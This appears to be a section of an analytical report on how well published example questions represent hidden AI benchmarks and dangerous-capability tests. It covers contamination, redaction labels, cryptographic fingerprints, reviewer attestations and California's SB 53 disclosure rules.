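### Separating leaks from difficulty

A model can score higher on public questions than on private ones because the public questions are easier or because it has seen them. To tell these apart, researchers can test a solver that can't have seen either set. If that solver does equally well on both, the sets are probably equally hard, and a gap in other models' scores suggests contamination or overfitting.

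*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares language models' scores on GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a newer set written to match it. Two models that predate GSM8K, one of them GPT-2, each scored nearly the same on both sets. But many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Their developers had probably improved the models' GSM8K scores more than their mathematical ability.

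The check would have revealed only a large difference in difficulty, because models as old as GPT-2 are poor at mathematics and probably solved few problems in either set. Testing people would work better, since a pupil who has never seen either set can still solve many of the problems.

The gap between public and private scores can also change for reasons unrelated to difficulty. ARC Prize monitors this gap and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. If a developer reports that its model does equally well on published and hidden questions, the published examples may therefore be representative, or the hidden questions may have leaked.

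### The cases side by side

The table shows how someone who judged each test by its visible part would have gone wrong.

| What people saw | What the rest was like | Direction of the error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on FrontierMath's research-level problems | Mostly undergraduate and graduate problems | Test looked harder | Comments didn't apply to 75% of problems in late November 2024, or 60% in February 2025 |
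| 23 FrontierMath competition problems, reweighted by tier | Harder within some tiers, it seems | Test looked easier | 18 points for o4-mini |
| 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI can see | 20 more from the same tier | Test looked harder | 30 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, possibly chance |
| 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 100 semi-private tasks, apparently harder | Test usually looked easier | Between −1 and 22 points |
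| Public ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Calibrated to match | Test looked slightly easier, if anything | 3 points for one solver, possibly chance |
| 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games | 110 harder and more varied games | Public games are easier, as the makers say | No score comparison |
| GSM8K | GSM1k, apparently about as hard | Many models looked better than they were | Little for two old models, substantial for many later ones |

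Some published examples make a test look easier than it is and others make it look harder, so readers can't correct for the error by always assuming that the test is harder. They also can't use the table to estimate how often examples misrepresent a test, because it covers only a few families of tests, chosen because someone had published a comparison. Test makers who find an embarrassing gap between their examples and the test may be less likely to publish a comparison.

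### Why publishers might choose unusual examples

Some reasons for choosing unusual examples are on record, while others are only plausible guesses about motives.

| Pressure on the choice | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Makers who want to prove that a test is hard show its hardest items | Epoch AI's announcement stressed difficulty and quoted medallists who had seen research-level problems | That Epoch AI chose those problems to make the test look harder |
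| Makers who want people to try a test show easy items | ARC Prize states that it did this for ARC-AGI-3 | None needed |
| Developers who argue that a model is safe show items that look close to the threat | Nothing | The whole claim |
| Safety review removes the most hazardous items | WMDP's makers withheld 122 biosecurity questions | That such items are also harder than the rest |

Epoch AI may have had an innocent reason for its choice, since looking at undergraduate problems would waste a Fields medallist's time. The quotations could have misled readers even if nobody intended it.

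A developer's incentive to pick examples close to the threat would depend on how its model scored. If the model failed the test, an example that looked like a real step in making a weapon would make the failure more reassuring. If the model did well, the same example would be alarming, so the developer might prefer one that looked academic. An easy-looking example helps the developer either way, since failing easy questions is reassuring and passing them isn't very alarming. No published evidence shows that developers choose examples for these reasons.

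Safety review is better documented, and it can go further than removing the worst items. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents software for screening biological designs made with AI. Every hazard test in the paper used safe proxies instead of real agents of concern. Even so, the paper doesn't distribute the test sequences. It does report the screening results and the number of records in one set, which has 482 toxin proxies and 362 harmless controls. Readers can judge the size of the test but not how closely the proxies resemble toxins.

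Hazardous items are probably harder than the others in some tests but not in all, since a well-known method can also be dangerous. Developers could check by comparing human scores on the items reviewers cleared and the items they withheld.

### How much this tells readers about dangerous tests

The same selection problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's competition shows that a developer who chooses a question by hand can misjudge how typical it is. Similarly, an eminent biologist's comment about a few questions may not apply to the rest, so readers should ask which questions the biologist saw and what share of the test they represent. ARC-AGI-2 suggests that developers can choose better examples if they test questions on people before deciding which to publish, although evidence from one solver is weak.

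The drop in scores from GSM8K to GSM1k is a poor guide to how much a sanitized example would mislead readers, because contamination matters less when only one question is public. The FrontierMath competition and ARC-AGI-1 are closer comparisons, but they involve 23 problems and 400 tasks respectively, while a report that follows the Frontier Model Forum's advice would contain one question.

Readers of these ordinary tests also had the big advantage of seeing every published question in full. Anyone could work through all 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and mathematicians could have checked the formula in the first FrontierMath sample. In a sanitized example, the redaction or substitution adds a second source of error.

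The two errors can add up or cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unrepresentative choice typically puts a reader's estimate of the average score off by 20 points, and redaction by another 15. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically √(20² + 15²) = 25 points. But they may not be independent, because reviewers may clear a question for publication because it is easy, and redaction may then hide what little difficulty it had, as it did with the yeast question. In that case both errors would make the test look too easy, and the combined error could be as large as 35 points.

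## How can a reader check an example without seeing the hidden test?

A developer can help readers check an example without publishing the rest of the test. The easiest way is to print a few notes beside it, though readers have to trust the notes. Publishing statements from outside reviewers or digital fingerprints of the hidden questions takes more work but requires less trust in the developer.

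### Notes on selection and cuts

A selection statement explains how the developer picked the example. It is most useful when it is specific, such as "we drew one question at random from all 60 and printed the first one we drew", because an employee, reviewer or regulator could later expose it if it were false. A careless developer risks much less by writing "This is a typical question", because people can disagree about what is typical.

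STREAM already requires a similar statement about the scored test. When a developer runs the model on only part of a test, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the report states how many items the full test has and how the developer chose the subset. They note that a subset of unusually difficult items could set too high a standard. A developer could cover the example in the same passage with one more sentence. Adding the example's difficulty percentile takes little extra work if the developer has scores for each question.

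A labelled redaction, such as "[TEMPERATURE, removed for public safety]", gives the type of content the developer removed and the reason, so a reader learns far more from it than from a black bar. The labels in STREAM's specimen question give the type of content and sometimes its length, but no reasons. Reasons matter because a developer that stops using a question can release passages hidden to prevent contamination, while hazardous passages may have to stay hidden. Giving reasons also makes it harder for a developer to pass off a trade secret as a danger to the public. The main drawback of labels is that they take an expert's time to write, since a careless label can reveal what the redaction was meant to hide.

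### California's rule on redactions

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes part of this a legal duty for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

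A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. If it does, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This is of limited help with example tasks. The law requires only summaries of the assessments, so a developer can leave out every test question without redacting anything. If a developer prints a question with parts blacked out, the rule may not apply, because the law doesn't require developers to publish the question. The rule also gives readers no right to see the stored text, though keeping it makes a later investigation possible.

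The law separately prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly described the easiest question on a weapons test as typical might break this rule, but someone would have to show that one sentence about an example was material.

### Choosing which questions to show

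A developer can draw the example question at random, as the EU's code requires for samples given to the regulator, but readers can't tell whether it drew once or kept drawing until it liked the result.

If a computer program writes the questions, nobody has to pick which ones to publish. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests language models on the calculations that hospital physicists do, such as working out how long to run a radiotherapy beam. Ten programs fill in clinical scenarios with random values and compute the answers. The public set has 300 calculations and 300 questions about checking a colleague's work, and the hidden set has 600 of each. Both sets come from the same programs at the same three levels of difficulty, so the public questions should be a good guide to the hidden ones. However, this method works only for questions a program can write and mark, which rules out most questions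 about failed experiments.

A developer can also publish sample questions that range from easy to hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemX*, a page in Stanford's measurement database, does this for a 143-item test of extracting data about chemicals, and shows which systems succeeded on each sample item. It has results for only three systems, whose average scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 out of 1. An "easy" item is therefore one on which these low-scoring systems did better than on the rest, and a specialist might rank the items quite differently.

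The hardest questions on a hazardous test may be too dangerous to print. The developer could then state how the hardest printable question ranks in difficulty among all the questions on the test. If it is harder than only two-thirds of them, readers know that they haven't seen any questions from the hardest third.

Readers can learn the most from retired questions, because a developer can publish them in full. Readers can then check the answer key for errors, look for shortcuts and judge the difficulty. The wait before publication can be short if the questions aren't hazardous. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten research problems for AI systems to attempt, with the answers encrypted. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the results came out nine days later.

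When questions are retired, someone has to write replacements. This is easy for Nusrat, who can generate a new hidden set with a new secret key if the current one leaks, but it takes much more work when experts have to write each question. Retired questions help readers judge the current test only if the replacements resemble them, and dangerous questions remain unsafe to publish even after they are retired.

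### Fingerprints of hidden questions

With a cryptographic commitment, a developer can keep a question secret now and prove later that it hasn't changed it. The steps are simple:

1. The developer saves the question, answer and rubric in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or make a different file that matches it.
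3. It publishes the fingerprint in the model report.
4. When it later releases the file, or shows it to a reviewer, anyone with the file can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if a developer published the yeast item with only the word "nitrogen" missing, a reader could try different nutrients in the gap until the fingerprint matched. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing tests with hashed answers, so that people can use the same kind of matching to check a proposed answer without having the answer key. The paper concedes in its conclusion that the method strikes an imperfect balance between verifying dangerous knowledge and keeping people from acquiring it.

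Anthropic uses commitments for software vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe few of the flaws the model had found, because over 99% were still unpatched. They published fingerprints of some of the hidden documents and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They also state that a fingerprint proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty.

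By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had 7,349 fingerprints in a public ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that a reader can download the released details of a flaw, compute their fingerprint and compare it with the ledger. If Anthropic edits the details before release, the new version gets a new fingerprint, and the old fingerprint stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

The ledger also shows two limits of the method. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the fingerprint. To be sure of a date, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time. Publishing a fingerprint also doesn't require anyone to release the document. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found ten undisclosed flaws that were past the company's 90-day window and 168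 more that would soon reach it. He adds that the policy's extensions and exceptions make it unclear when publication is due.

Nusrat has used the method for an AI test. He published one fingerprint of the values in all 1,200 hidden items, and others of the wording and the grading software. A reader who later gets the items can check whether he dropped or altered any of them after seeing the scores.

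After testing the models, Nusrat read the professional guideline on radiation shielding and found that his hardest shielding questions departed from it on one point and left another unspecified. Of the nine calculations marked wrong across the four best models, four had followed the guideline. An earlier check, in which a second program agreed with the first on 60,000 items, missed the problem because both programs followed the same written specification. A reader can use the fingerprints to confirm that the questions stayed the same, but not that they were right. Nusrat kept the original grading and reported how much the two faults changed the results.

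Fingerprints can also make a random draw checkable. Suppose a developer numbers its 60 questions, publishes a fingerprint of each, and announces that it will use next Saturday's lottery number to pick the example. If the number is 4,719,023, dividing it by 60 leaves a remainder of 23, and adding one gives question 24. If the developer prints a different question, a reviewer with the files can tell. If question 24 is too dangerous to print even with cuts, the developer can say so and move on to question 25.

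More advanced cryptography could establish some facts about the hidden test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) notes that a score on a private test means nothing by itself, though a shared fingerprint lets people compare two models on the same test. It suggests adding zkSNARKs, short proofs that confirm a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. A developer might use them to prove that an example belongs to the committed test and that its recorded expert score is close to the median. The proof wouldn't show that the developer recorded the score honestly or that the answer was correct.

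### What an outside reviewer can confirm

Someone has to read the hidden questions to find out whether they are any good. STREAM lets a developer leave out hazardous details if an independent body has received them and issues an attestation, but readers would learn very little from an attestation that only confirms receipt.

In a useful attestation about an example, the reviewer confirms having compared it with the hidden questions, and says how many of them they read and who chose them. A reviewer who reads 20 questions picked by the developer, like any other reader, sees only what the developer chose to show. The reviewer also states whether the example matches the rest in difficulty and content, whether the answer keys looked right, and whether the redactions removed only what their labels describe. If the reviewer also lists the fingerprints of the files, the developer can't swap the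 questions afterwards.

The number of questions a reviewer reads matters a good deal. If seven of a test's 60 questions had wrong answer keys, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have only a 5% chance of seeing none of the seven. A clean result from 20 questions therefore makes an error rate much above one in ten unlikely, provided the reviewer notices every mistake. Reading the whole test would be better. If each question took six minutes, like the yeast item in the invented example with the brewers, a specialist could read all 60 in six hours. Long laboratory protocols would take much more time, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. ISED Canada would share such datasets only in limited cases, after careful vetting, with people who have a legitimate need to see them.

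Readers also need to know about the reviewer. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things an evaluator should report, including its identity, the resources it could use and how others reviewed its work. According to the paper, most existing evaluation reports leave out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

A reviewer could vouch for an example question with the kind of wording the nonprofit evaluator METR uses in two documents, though both concern reports about risk and neither vouches for an example question. Near the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing else important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic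 risk report, is more specific about its evidence. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the review, METR also tries to flag any conclusion that depends on nonpublic evidence.

### Who controls the redactions

An attestation is worth less if the developer can edit it. SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication, and they can point out confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio controls the analysis and the write-up, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate.

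METR had less control over what it published when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its post that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Favourable statements are weaker evidence under such an agreement because OpenAI could have blocked unfavourable ones, though there is no sign that it used this power to remove criticism.

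SecureBio is independent of developers, but it writes some of the tests they use, so it would be a poor judge of whether its own questions are good. It could easily say how typical an example is. It also reports only overall scores, so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for. Reporting a score for one published example would break that rule unless SecureBio had first retired the question.

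### Claims that a model lacks an ability

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they make an "inability safety claim", an argument that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. They say publishing should be less risky in these cases because the evaluator has already checked that the dangerous ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to review the claim.

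The first reason is weak for test questions. An answer key written by experts is just as useful to an attacker whether the model passed or failed. The reason is stronger for the model's own answers, since a failed attempt probably teaches an attacker little. Contamination also remains a problem, because the developer may want to reuse the questions on its next, more capable model.

The second reason is much stronger, because wrong answer keys, refusals and poor prompting all make a model look less capable than it is. In STREAM's sample text, a developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. If one answer key in ten were wrong, a model that deserved 61% would score about 55%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it lacks those skills. Guessable questions and contamination raise scores, so they are a bigger worry when a developer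 claims that a model has an ability.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can also do more harm than overestimating them, because the developer may release the model with too few safeguards rather than add unnecessary ones. If people can download the model's weights, the developer can't undo the release.

If a company publishes examples whenever its model fails a test, readers will guess what happened when it publishes none, and the missing example may itself draw attention to a dangerous model. Developers can avoid this by deciding what to publish before they run the test. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports to state whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after testing.

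The experts are therefore right that claims that a model lacks a capability need more outside checking, but this doesn't require publishing more of the dangerous questions. The most useful additions are probably the refusal rate, an account of how hard the developer tried to get good answers from the model, and a reviewer's check of the answer keys.

### A model entry for the yeast item

Suppose the yeast item came from a hazardous test of 60 questions, and only the organism's name and the confirming test were dangerous to publish. The developer could print everything else, including the diagnosis. Beside it would go the earlier note on scores and difficulty, with a line stating that the people and the model all answered the uncut question, and then the following (all the details are invented):

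> We numbered the 60 questions and published a fingerprint of each on 2 March. We used the lottery number of 7 March to choose one, which was question 24, and did not draw again. For public safety, we removed the organism's name in three places, the last two sentences of the answer, which describe the confirming test, and the rubric line that grades that test. We will keep the full text for five years. An outside reviewer read the uncut question and 20 others that it chose at random, and checked all 21 against our fingerprints. It found this question harder than 12 of the 20. Fifteen of the 20 also ask for a diagnosis, and the other five ask for a plan. The reviewer also found that one of the 20 has a wrong answer key and that our labels for the cuts are accurate. We paid the reviewer's costs and could ask it to remove hazardous details or trade secrets, but not findings. We asked for no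 changes.

These additions total fewer than 200 words. The selection note and the fingerprints make it hard to swap in an easier question. The reviewer's figures show that a quarter of the test may require planning, which a reader couldn't learn from the yeast question.

Readers need to know about the wrong answer key, even though it is embarrassing. Finding one wrong key in a sample of 20 suggests about three in the whole test, although a sample this small is consistent with as many as 12. The developer should have someone check the remaining keys, publish new fingerprints beside the old ones for any questions it corrects, and report the model's score with both the old and corrected keys.
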